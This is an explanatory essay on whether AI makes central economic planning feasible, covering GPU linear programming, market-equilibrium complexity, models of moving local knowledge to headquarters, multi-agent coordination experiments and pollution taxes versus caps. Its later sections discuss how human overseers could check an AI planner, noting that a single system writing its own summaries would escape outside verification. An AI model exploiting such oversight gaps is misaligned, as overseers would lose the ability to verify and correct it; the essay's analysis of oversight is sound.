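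Deza and colleagues used a first-order method, whereas Shalizi's formula is based on an older interior-point method. Interior-point methods have to break a huge matrix into factors, one step after another, and *D-PDLP* (2026) explains why that work is hard to share among many machines. First-order methods mostly multiply the matrix by lists of numbers, which GPUs do very quickly. Specialists used to think these methods too inaccurate for general use, according to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025). The version that Deza and colleagues used adjusts quantities in response to the current shadow prices, then adjusts the shadow prices in response to shortages and surpluses, and repeats. This is much like Lange's trial-and-error pricing.

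The record problem was much simpler than a national economy. It modeled a made-up distribution network in which 34 products move from 20,000 factories per product through 20,000 warehouses to five stores. It had only about three coefficients per variable, while a plan with 60 inputs per good would have about 20 times as many. The 32 minutes also leave out the time to prepare the input files.

Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Deza and colleagues needed eight hours and 935,040 rounds of adjustment to locate sources of heat from temperature readings, a problem with only 31.6 million variables. They did not solve a version with fewer readings. The 13.6-billion-variable problem needed only 4,600 rounds. If a national plan of that size needed as many rounds as the heat problem, the same 76 GPUs would take about four and a half days, or about three months if the plan had 20 times as many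 coefficients. Large AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so the calculation could be faster, but extra GPUs do not always help. On one shipping problem, four GPUs were slightly slower than one because they spent so long exchanging data.

A thousand years was therefore far too pessimistic for a well-behaved linear program, and even a difficult one of that size now looks like days or months of work. Shalizi's formula gave a worst-case bound rather than a forecast. In *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated April 2025), he still held that planning work grows faster than the number of variables, and that claim has held up much better. The results of Deza and colleagues fit it, though the work grew more slowly than he had assumed. One of their distribution problems had 2.7 times as many variables as another and took about 6.5 times as much GPU time, which would mean that work grows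 as n^1.9. But the two problems had different shapes and ran on different chips, so they are thin evidence for any exponent.

### Finding a market equilibrium

A linear program has one objective, but a market has many people, each with their own wants and a budget that depends on the prices of what they sell. How hard it is to find equilibrium prices depends on what people want. Known methods are fast if everyone is willing to swap goods at fixed rates, such as two apples for a pear. But if people want goods in fixed combinations, such as left and right shoes, and pay for them by selling other goods, no known method is fast in every case.

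Cockshott and Cottrell cite a 2006 result by Xiaotie Deng and Li-Sha Huang that finding an equilibrium can be NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, which people have sought for decades without success. Cockshott and Cottrell accept that no planning computer could solve such a problem, but argue that no market could either. If the market is a kind of computer, as Lange held, doubling the number of traders doubles its computing power, but the work needed to find an equilibrium can grow much faster than that.

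This is a good reply to anyone who compares a real planner with an ideal market. It is weaker against Hayek, who praised markets for adapting quickly and whose argument didn't require them to reach equilibrium. The hardness results also concern worst cases, and the problem might be easier for an actual economy.

None of these results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. Shalizi's formula describes algorithms that already exist, so it needs no such conjecture. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P differs from NP, which is still an open question. Cockshott and Cottrell wrote that the computing time needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially, which is more than NP-hardness implies, but their argument only requires that time to grow faster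 than the number of traders.

The refutation doesn't give planners much practical help either. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places. Delivery planners face versions of this problem every day.

Shalizi also describes a result by the economist Rob Axtell that favours markets. If people trade in pairs whenever both gain, they come close to an equilibrium in a time that grows only as n² × log(1/ε). A market a thousand times larger then takes a million times longer, not 30 billion times. But the outcome depends on who met whom, and people may have traded at different prices. Trading in pairs is quicker partly because it can stop at any outcome that leaves no further gains from trade, while a planner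 has to find the best plan by some chosen standard.

### A simulated contest between a planner and markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in the same simulated economies of 150 sectors. The planner solves x = Ax + d using demand data that contain some error. In the first market, 140 firms respond to prices that move with shortages over ten periods. The second, called the "meta-market", has extra hedging and smoother prices. A scoring program combines eleven kinds of failure, such as unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single loss.

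In the main ten runs, the planner's mean loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market. The planner also did best in another hundred simulated economies and under every set of weights that Fernández Salguero tried.

His own paper explains why this is weak evidence for planning:

- The planner uses the recipe table, while the firms neither see it nor buy inputs according to it.
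- The program assigns firms to sectors at random and lets none enter later. In a typical run 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all.
- The planner follows a rule that lifts essential goods towards 94% of demand where capacity allows, and unmet demand for essentials is one of the main things that the scoring program penalises. The markets have no such rule.
- The code fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.
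- The scoring program compares the planner's total output with what people want to consume. In the four-good economy, this would be like letting households burn all 34,896 tons of coal, including the 14,896 that industry needs.

The simulated market had little chance of outperforming planning because two-fifths of its sectors were empty. Fernández Salguero calls his program a prototype and says it does not show that planning is better. His firmest finding is that his computer needed less than a hundredth of a second for the basic calculations in an economy of 2,600 sectors, and he concludes that computation is not what limits planning.

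### Recalculating before the plan goes out of date

A computer is fast enough for planning if it can recalculate the plan before changes in the economy make the old one outdated. Samothrakis proposes calculating a new plan every night from figures that factories and households send in daily. Cockshott and Cottrell also thought planners could balance a continent-sized economy daily.

If all inputs, outputs and consumer demand grew by 10%, the planners could multiply the old plan by 1.1. They need to recalculate only when proportions change, for example because a mine floods or a new product replaces an old one. Even then, the computer can start from the old plan. If people in the four-good economy wanted 1% more coal, balancing would take about 12 rounds starting from the old figures, instead of 20 from scratch.

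Lange complained that markets are slow to correct their errors, and Cockshott and Cottrell estimate that a planner could adjust about a dozen times faster. Each round of correction in a market takes as long as moving goods or building factories, while a planner can run a dozen rounds on a computer and then move the goods once. This comparison assumes that firms never look ahead. A firm with a good forecasting model can skip some of the rounds too, and a planner with wrong data still has to make corrections after the goods have moved.

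How much an economy changes while a plan is being calculated depends on how fast the economy grows and how long the calculation takes. If output doubled every year, it would grow by 0.004% during a 32-minute calculation, by about 0.9% in four and a half days, and by about 19% in three months. If output doubled every month, it would grow by about 11% in four and a half days and eightfold in three months, so a plan that took three months to calculate would be for an economy an eighth of the size of the one it was applied to.

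Over several years, an economy could also outgrow its planning computers. Suppose that the number of kinds of goods, n, and the available computing power both double every year. If the work grew in proportion to n, a half-hour calculation would still take half an hour after five years. If it grew as n^1.9, the calculation would take about 12 hours, and at Shalizi's n^3.5, more than four months. But the number of kinds of goods might not grow that quickly, since much of the economy's growth could come from making more of the existing ones.

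People who only oversee an economy need far less calculation than this. Shalizi counts central banks as planners of a sort, because they set certain prices, but he thinks their problem is probably much easier to compute. A central bank that took all night to run its model would add one day to the six and a half weeks between its meetings.

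## Whether local knowledge can be moved to the centre

Hayek thought that planners could never collect many of the facts they need from the people on the spot, and a fast computer is no use without those facts. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, disagrees. In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023), he predicted that data and AI would make a planned economy workable within about three decades. The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek. In a statement that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, it said that productive knowledge is local and fleeting, and that a centralised intelligence would have as much trouble collecting it as planners did.

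Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out when moving knowledge to the centre would be worthwhile. Their model is about firms, but they apply its lessons to whole economies.

### Who should own the café

A café chain, for example, has a headquarters and several local managers. Each café needs ovens and somebody's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and neither is worth anything without the other. Headquarters and the managers first settle who owns what. They then decide how much effort to put into things no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what local people like to eat. Finally, they produce together and divide the proceeds. Owners can threaten to carry on alone, so they get a better share and have more reason to make the effort.

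Suppose that a café manager cannot pass on her knowledge to anyone else. Headquarters cannot run the café without her even if it owns it, so ownership gives headquarters no extra reason to invest. But it gives the manager less reason to learn about the neighbourhood, because she would lose the use of the ovens if she and headquarters stopped working together. Output is therefore higher if managers own their cafés. This is Hayek's conclusion, reached here through incentives.

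If AI can copy what the manager knows, headquarters can own both the cafés and the knowledge, and run all the branches together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for the gain from coordination, the factor by which running the branches together raises what a little more effort produces. The parameter *a* is what managers produce alone, as a fraction of what the same effort would produce with headquarters' help.

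The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add when everyone joins in random order. With two managers and a headquarters there are six possible orders. In three of them a manager joins before headquarters does, and her effort produces a if she owns her café and nothing if she does not. In one order she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and her effort produces 1 if she owns her café and λ if headquarters owns both. In the other two she joins last, and ownership makes no difference. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is more than 1/6 + a/2, or

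λ > 1 + 3a

Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafés, so whenever λ passes this threshold, central ownership produces more overall.

### How many units a headquarters can handle

Even when knowledge can travel, somebody at headquarters has to use it. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them. The gain from coordination then appears only in those K, while all N managers have lost their cafés. Central ownership wins if

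λ > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table gives this threshold for 100 cafés.

| Cafés that headquarters can handle | a = 0 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With a = 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle ten cafés, coordination would have to make effort 12 times as productive, which is hard to believe. If headquarters can handle all 100, a gain of about 20% is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is quickly raising this capacity, K, because models can process hundreds or thousands of pages at once and look up more as needed.

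The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own investment matters a great deal. The comparison also assumes that headquarters takes over every café or none. If it took over only the ten it could handle, it would need a gain of about 20% in those ten rather than a twelvefold gain. For a private firm, K therefore limits how large a centrally run business can grow, and the full factor of N/K applies only to a planner who must take over everything.

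K also depends on speed, because it counts the units that headquarters can handle within one decision cycle. Suppose headquarters can make 100 decisions a day and each of 100 cafés needs one. If business speeds up and each café needs ten decisions a day, headquarters can handle only ten cafés, and the threshold is back at 12. Faster computers favour central control only if computing speeds up more than the business does.

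### Copying what people cannot explain

Some local knowledge is already in records that AI can read. Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words, is harder to collect. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave driving as an example, since nobody learns to drive by studying the theory of the motor car. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that a machine can learn from recordings of experts at work, without anyone stating the rules. Self-driving cars show that machines can copy a skill that people cannot fully explain.

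Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, written partly in answer to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, accepts the example of driving but calls it a narrow physical task. The essay contrasts driving with the work of a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is in trouble, relying on his manner, their past dealings and what she knows of the town. Somebody has to decide which of these things to record, and a machine trained on the records inherits that person's idea of what matters. This is a real difficulty, but a bank needs to know who will repay, not to reproduce her experience, and it could test a machine's predictions against hers.

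Retail chains were moving decisions to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each shop stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to market concentration. The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and across the private sector the equivalent figure has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

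The two companies are good evidence that computers let a headquarters run more shops. The concentration figures are weaker evidence, because they measure shares of sales rather than who makes the decisions, and mergers can raise them without any new technology. Neither is much evidence about planning an economy. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, the economist Sinclair Davidson (2024) argues that planning inside a firm works only because markets outside it supply prices, much as Mises said of state-owned factories. Walmart, for example, can work out whether a product is worth its shelf space because it buys and sells at market prices.

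### What would keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program next to an exchange can react sooner than one in another city, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Machines trained on past data may fail in rare cases, such as an unusual scan that an experienced radiologist would recognise. Even contracts between machines cannot cover every eventuality, so a local agent may need the authority to act. Laws can also stop decisions from being centralised, through merger control, privacy rules, or licences that require a human doctor or pilot.

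They think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They add that local decisions may do better during the transition, because quick reactions are especially valuable in periods of turbulence and innovation. That turbulence might never end in an economy that doubled every year.

AI could also move knowledge outwards. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, points out that a franchise often keeps its tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains at head office, while the branches follow a manual. With AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would have less reason to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect centralisation wherever the gains from coordination are large. Who is right depends on whose knowledge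 AI copies more easily and on whether small firms get AI as good as large firms have. The model assumes answers to both questions. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of the firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

### Knowledge that trading creates

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether the manager's knowledge can be moved, which assumes that it already exists. Economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek object to that assumption. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, say that the knowledge planners need "only emerges through the exchange of property rights". On this view, no computer, however powerful, could move that knowledge to the centre before people trade, because it would not yet exist.

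The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people who had never asked for one bought it. A planner could not have known to make it from any record of what people said they wanted.

But a planner could also have made a batch of Walkmans and put them in the shops, and Barone had expected a socialist ministry to run experiments. This example shows that somebody has to try things, but not that they must own a company. Boettke and colleagues have a better argument. They regard noticing an opportunity as a skill that people exercise in a particular setting, and a planning board replaces many people who might notice something with a few. AI doesn't change this in their view, because firms can use it too, and thousands of firms with AI will together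 use more knowledge than one board with AI. They may well be right, but the firms would give up the gains from coordination that λ measures, and Boettke and colleagues do not estimate how large those gains are.

Dapprich and Greenwood argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that advances in computing matter a good deal to whether planning is feasible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is closer to the Austrians. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he argues that AI will remain poor at predicting systems whose parts influence one another. But entrepreneurs can't predict those systems reliably either, so a planner would only need to match them.

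Emanuele Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that planning is impossible in principle. A speed camera reacts to passing cars, and a chess program works out how to reach a goal that somebody gave it. He says only a person can abandon a goal and choose a new one, as entrepreneurs do whenever they start something nobody planned. In a footnote he rules out AI with general human abilities, on the grounds that people cannot model anything as complex as the human mind. His case against planning therefore rests on a prediction about AI, and his reason for it is unconvincing, because engineers taught cars to drive without modelling the driver's mind.

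Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues more modestly that a machine has no preferences of its own, so people must tell it what to prioritize. An AI agent in a market would also need such instructions, and its owner could provide them.

These arguments support trading more than they support having humans do it. AI agents could launch products, compete and go bankrupt on behalf of human owners, and would discover things by doing so. Knowledge would then stay dispersed, as Hayek wanted, but among machines working too fast for people to follow.

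### Bad reports and bad motives

Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, concede more to AI than most critics of planning do. They write that AI "seriously undermines" the arguments of Mises and Hayek, since phones, sensors and production software already record much of what planners would need. They still expect planning to fail, partly because managers would gain resources by giving planners misleading data, much as some drivers put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use a carpool lane. One false figure can then cause errors all along a supply chain.

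Markets make many mistakes too, but losses end them fairly quickly. Gmeiner and Harper cite figures showing that about 40% of new consumer products fail and that half of the American businesses founded in 2012 had closed within five years. A planner would need another way to catch its mistakes. Because the data would be unreliable, Gmeiner and Harper would let an AI planner make only small changes at a time, and they are unsure whether it would decide any faster than today's bureaucracies. A planner limited to small changes would lose much of the advantage that Lange expected from computers.

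Daron Acemoglu disputes the premise that better information would lead to better decisions. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, he points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to extract as much grain as he could while millions starved. Acemoglu also calls it "a very big if" whether AI could gather and process as much information as markets do. He worries more about a few AI companies centralising information inside market economies, and favours regulation to keep it dispersed.

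### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a small version of the choice between central and local control. In some runs a single AI agent, the coordinator, served a group of users. In others each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The groups shared an overnight computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a clinic's full calendar, or a joint order or booking.

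The table gives results for one of the models, Claude Opus 5. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The other figures are shares of the best achievable result.

| Setting | Coordinator | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | above the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 |
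| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Averaged over the models, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request in the joint orders and bookings about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents often had the facts but failed to use them. In half of the clinic scenarios, patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. In the joint orders, users' agents nearly always sent the key request to the agent that was about to pay, but it arrived before that agent paid only about half to two-thirds of the time. The late information that Hayek complained about here counts against the decentralised arrangement.

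Paliskara and colleagues used simple remedies. At the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. For the computing budget, they added a lead agent that ranked jobs by value, though groups of 16 still did worse than the coordinator.

The experiments favour a coordinator over agents that can only talk to each other. They don't test markets, where Hayek expected prices to coordinate dispersed people, because nobody could bid for computing time or an appointment. The groups were also small, with 52 agents at most, so the coordinator could take in everybody's requests (K = N in the café model).

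### How much a human overseer can take in

Moving knowledge to a central machine does not move it to the people who oversee the machine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate, from a 1990 book by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, an overseer who concentrated for eight hours would take in about 1.7 million bits. In an economy with a million firms, that is fewer than two yes-or-no answers a day about each firm. Even if this rough estimate is a hundred times too low, the overseer would learn at most a line of text about each firm a day.

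A thousand overseers could take in a thousand times as much as one, but each would know only a small part of it and would have to explain it to the others. The ministry would then have Hayek's problem among its own staff. Growth makes this worse, because the same overseers can give each firm only half as much attention when the number of firms doubles.

Overseers therefore have to work from summaries, as central banks already do, and it matters who writes them. When many firms trade with each other, a statistician can check one firm's figures against its suppliers' invoices and its rivals' prices. If a single system held all the knowledge and ran all the firms, it would also produce the summaries, and nobody outside it would have separate records to check them against. Gmeiner and Harper expect elected officials in an AI-planned economy to depend on programmers' explanations and to be held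 responsible for decisions they may not control.

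## Steering by prices, caps and checkable results

The market price of steel summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, without any single party writing the summary. An overseer can look it up without asking any of them for a report. Overseers can also steer without following individual decisions, by taxing something they want less of or by capping the total and leaving firms to decide how to stay within the cap.

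### Prices as summaries

An economy with n products has n prices, but a full table of which products are used to make which has n² entries, one for each pair. For a million products, Cockshott and Cottrell's comparison gives a million prices and a trillion entries. Most of those entries are zero, so the actual saving from using prices is smaller. With about 60 inputs per product, as in their planning test, the table has 60 million nonzero entries.

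A million prices are still a lot to read, but most stay the same from one day to the next. Cockshott and Cottrell calculate that a price that changes once a year carries about 12 bits of information on the day it changes and almost none on other days. If a million prices each changed once a year, an overseer who took in 60 bits a second could read a day's changes in about ten minutes. If every price changed daily, reading one day's changes would take about two working days. At machine speed, overseers would therefore have to rely on averages of prices, such as an inflation index.

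Cockshott and Cottrell argue that prices don't reduce the total amount of communication a market needs. Firms in a market have to ask for quotes as well as send orders. In a planned economy, they would tell the planners once which inputs each product needs and then report only their stocks, so later rounds would need about half as much information. But if an economy grew quickly because firms kept finding new methods, they would have to keep sending new lists of inputs, and much of the saving would disappear.

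### Why an efficient plan has to reveal prices

Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation by questioning people must also reveal prices that support it. An allocation is efficient if no other has a higher total value, adding up its value in money to each person. Prices support it if, at those prices, everyone would choose what the allocation gives them and no other allocation would bring in more revenue.

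Suppose Ann values a painting at $70 and Ben values it at $50. An auctioneer proposes selling it to Ann for $60. Ann agrees to buy it and Ben agrees to go without, so a stranger can conclude that Ann values it at least as much as Ben does, although neither has said how much they value it.

Suppose Ann and Ben reach the same result through a different conversation in which nobody mentions a price. To be sure that Ann should have the painting, the stranger must have heard enough to rule out every case in which Ben values it more. So, given what the stranger has heard, the lowest value Ann could place on it must be at least as high as the highest value Ben could. Any figure between those two is a price at which Ann would buy and Ben would not. The general proof extends this reasoning to any number of people and goods.

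The theorem assumes that people know what each allocation is worth to them, regardless of what others know, and that money can compensate anyone who gets less. It also assumes that people answer truthfully, so it doesn't help with managers who lie to planners.

The prices may differ from person to person and may apply to whole bundles of goods. Thirty indivisible items make more than a billion possible bundles, and in the worst case the procedure has to reveal a price for every bundle. Nisan and Segal show that accepting an approximate answer does not generally avoid this. One price per item is enough if the goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in one price never makes anyone want less of the others.

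An AI planner that had found an efficient allocation by questioning firms would therefore also have supporting prices, and overseers could demand to see them. The list of prices would be a readable summary only if it was short.

### Checking a plan without redoing it

Prices can also serve as a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone check a result without redoing the work that found it. Suppose that a factory makes two products and has three workshops, with 4, 12 and 18 hours available. One unit of the first product is worth 3 and takes an hour in the first workshop and three in the third. One unit of the second is worth 5 and takes two hours in the second workshop and two in the third. If x and y are the amounts of the two products, the planner has to maximise

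3x + 5y

subject to x ≤ 4, 2y ≤ 12 and 3x + 2y ≤ 18.

A computer proposes x = 2 and y = 6, which is worth 36. To prove that no plan is worth more, it also gives shadow prices of 0, 1.5 and 1 for an hour in the first, second and third workshops. At those prices, the hours in one unit of the first product cost 3 × 1 = 3, and the hours in one unit of the second cost 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 5. Each product is worth exactly what its hours cost, so no plan can be worth more than all the available hours, which cost 4 × 0 + 12 × 1.5 + 18 × 1 = 36.

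The same check works for plans that are nearly optimal. If the computer had proposed a plan worth 35, the shadow prices would prove that it was worth at most 1 less than the best plan.

Checking a large plan takes much less computation than finding one. Deza and colleagues' 32-minute calculation took 4,600 rounds of adjustment, and checking its answer would take roughly as much arithmetic as one round, or less than half a second on the same machines. The overseers would need their own computer, but the checking program could be short enough for people to inspect.

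Certificates of this kind can fail when a plan includes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a flight is worth 100 and needs two pilots, and the airline has only one. The best plan is not to fly, which is worth 0. But each pilot's shadow price must be at least 50 for two pilots to cost as much as the flight is worth. The airline's one pilot is then worth at least 50, so the shadow prices can't rule out a plan worth more than 0.

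Even a perfect certificate is no evidence that the data are true or the goal is right. If the third workshop really had 12 hours instead of 18, the proposed plan would be impossible, although the arithmetic would still be correct. If each unit of the second product also did 4 worth of damage to the neighbours, it would be worth 1 instead of 5. The best plan would then be x = 4 and y = 3, worth 15, while the certified plan would be worth 12. Shalizi considers this kind of planning entirely possible when planners have good data, an unambiguous objective and a problem of limited scope. Overseers would have to check the data and the objective by other means, and check separately that the machines carried out the plan.

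### A tax or a cap

An overseer who leaves production to firms can set a price or a quantity. To reduce pollution, for instance, a government can tax each ton or limit the number of tons. If it knew every firm's costs, it could get the same result either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) worked out which is better when the government does not know those costs.

Suppose the government expects it to be best for firms to clean up 50 tons of pollution, because at that point one more ton would cost them $10 and benefit the public by $10. Each further ton costs $2 more than the last. The government must act before it knows whether costs will be $2 a ton higher or lower than expected. It can order firms to clean up 50 tons, or it can tax pollution at $10 a ton, in which case firms clean up as long as that costs them less than the tax.

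If costs turn out $2 higher, the taxed firms stop at 49 tons. The 50th ton would have cost them between $10 and $12, so they save about $11 by leaving it. Whether society gains depends on how quickly the benefit of cleaning up each further ton falls. If it falls by $1 per ton, the public loses $10.50 and the tax does better than the order by $0.50. If it falls by $3 per ton, the public loses $11.50 and the tax does worse by $0.50. The result is the same if costs turn out lower and firms clean up 51 tons.

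Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price is

s(B'' + C'') / (2C''C'')

where s is the variance of the cost surprises, B'' the slope of marginal benefit (a negative number) and C'' the slope of marginal cost. Here s is 4 and C'' is 2. With B'' = −1 the formula gives 4 × 1 / 8 = 0.5 in favour of the tax, and with B'' = −3 it gives 0.5 in favour of the cap. Uncertainty about benefits drops out unless it is linked to uncertainty about costs, because it harms both methods equally.

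Setting quantities is therefore better than setting prices when missing the target slightly does great harm. One of Weitzman's examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be a disaster, so a government should order the flights instead of naming a price and waiting to see how many flights airlines offer. Another is a shortage of specialised ball bearings, which can idle every factory further along the production line. He saw no general reason to prefer prices, since choosing the right price takes the same information as choosing the right quantity. He also noted that private companies almost never run their own departments by setting internal prices and letting each one maximise its profit.

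A price can also lead to much larger errors than a cap. If each further ton cost only $0.50 more than the last, a $2 surprise would move the taxed firms four tons off target, and with B'' = −1 the cap would be better by 4. This could matter in an economy run by AI, where firms whose machines can build more machines might expand without their costs rising much. They would then react very strongly to a tax set slightly too high or too low.

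### Instruments that must last for many doublings

Ideally, the government would announce what firms should do in every possible situation. Weitzman thought this impossible, partly because conditions would have changed by the time the government finished the list. So it sets one number, either a tax or a cap, and keeps it until the next revision. If it could revise that number continually and firms responded at once, the choice between a tax and a cap would hardly matter.

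The choice matters more when the economy changes quickly between revisions. If the variance of cost surprises grows in proportion to time, a legislature that acts every five years faces five times the variance of one that acts every year. The advantage of 0.5 in the example then becomes 2.5, whichever option it favors.

Growth adds a problem that the formula leaves out. Suppose an economy emits 100 tons of a pollutant, and its output doubles four times before the legislature revisits the policy. If the tax stays the same and production methods do not change, emissions reach 1,600 tons. If there is instead a cap that stays at 100 tons, firms have to cut emissions per unit of output by 94%, whatever that costs. A slow legislature therefore has to decide in advance whether to risk too much damage or too much expense.

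Fast growth can also change the slopes. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) explains why most economists favour a tax on carbon dioxide. The damage depends on the total stock in the air, and five or ten years of emissions add so little to it that the harm from one more ton barely changes. But suppose that a year's emissions of some gas equal 1% of the stock. Five years of constant emissions would add 5%, while emissions that doubled every year would add 31%. The harm from each extra ton could then rise a good deal before anyone revised the tax, which strengthens the case for a cap.

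Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, studied how the time between policy decisions affects the choice between a tax and a quota. In their model, a tax is better if the slope of damages divided by the slope of firms' costs is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.535 when policy is set every year and about 0.009 when it is set every ten years. It falls because, under a tax, an unexpected change in firms' costs shifts the stock of pollution further from its intended level the longer a decision stands. They estimated the ratio for greenhouse gases at only about 0.00002, so the tax was still clearly better in their model.

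That result doesn't directly apply to a machine-speed economy, because firms in the model are just as slow as the regulator and each cost surprise lasts for only one period. New technology affects costs for much longer. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, argue that comparing slopes is therefore the wrong test for climate change. A cheap new way to cut emissions will also reduce future emissions, so a ton released today joins a smaller stock and does less harm. Firms under a fixed tax would respond to the invention as if the harm were unchanged, and cut too much.

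### Taxes and caps that adjust themselves

Legislatures can avoid some of these errors by passing a rule for changing the number instead of the number itself. The US already raises its income-tax brackets with inflation each year, without a new vote in Congress.

Karp and Traeger (2025), in *Smart Cap*, point out that regulators lack information partly because firms change their decisions more often than regulators revise policy. The 2008 recession, for example, reduced European firms' need to emit carbon dioxide and helped push down the price of emission permits. The EU could have prevented some of that price fall by announcing beforehand how the number of permits would change with GDP.

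Indexing to GDP suits some rules better than others. A tax exemption for small firms should rise as their turnover rises. But a pollution cap that rose with GDP would allow 16 times the pollution after four doublings, which makes sense only if the air can absorb it. GDP figures are also published with a delay, which matters more the faster the economy grows.

Market prices are available at once, so some rules use them instead. Under a cap with tradable permits, the regulator can promise to sell more permits whenever their price reaches a ceiling and buy them back when it falls to a floor. California has partly adopted this system. Weitzman notes that a well-chosen mixture of tax and cap does at least as well as either alone, because each is a special case of the mixture. But if growth kept raising the demand for permits, their price would soon reach the ceiling and stay there, and the system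 would become a fixed tax.

Karp and Traeger propose a cap that adjusts smoothly. The regulator issues a fixed number of permits and announces a rule that sets how many tons each permit allows, based on the permit's market price. Suppose one more ton does $10 of damage plus 10 cents for every ton emitted, and there are 100 permits. The regulator chooses the rule so that the cost of emitting a ton always equals the damage it does.

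| Price of a permit | Tons allowed per permit | Total emissions | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | 0.5 | 50 tons | $15 |
| $20 | 1 | 100 tons | $20 |
| $60 | 2 | 200 tons | $30 |
| $200 | 4 | 400 tons | $50 |

If firms' costs rise and they bid the permit price up from $20 to $60, the cap doubles, but firms pay 50% more per ton. The regulator needs to know how damage rises with emissions, but not why firms want more permits or what it costs them to cut emissions. If the economy doubles several times, the regulator must be right about damage far outside the range anyone has observed. According to Karp and Traeger, the closest existing system is the EU's market stability reserve, which handles surplus permits in a more complicated way.

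Regulators could also let firms save permits for later or borrow them from future years. Weitzman tested this in a model where firms learn their costs two periods before the regulator does, much as they might in a machine-speed economy. He found that either a fixed tax or a fixed cap always does better than saving and borrowing. But the regulator in his model never acts between the two periods. Pizer and Prest (2020), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, let the government revise its policy between periods. The permit price then depends on what firms expect the government to do next, and so does the choice between a tax and a cap. If the market moves much faster than the legislature, the permit price could mostly reflect what firms expect the next law to be.

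### What prices leave out, and how firms game targets

Someone has to notice a harm before a government can tax or cap it. Economists have known since Arthur Pigou's work in 1920 that a tax can make polluters pay for damage that market prices leave out, but finding the damage can take decades. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. If an economy doubled every year, its output would grow about 8,000-fold in the 13 years between the warning and the treaty. Self-adjusting rules don't help with a harm that nobody has written a rule for yet.

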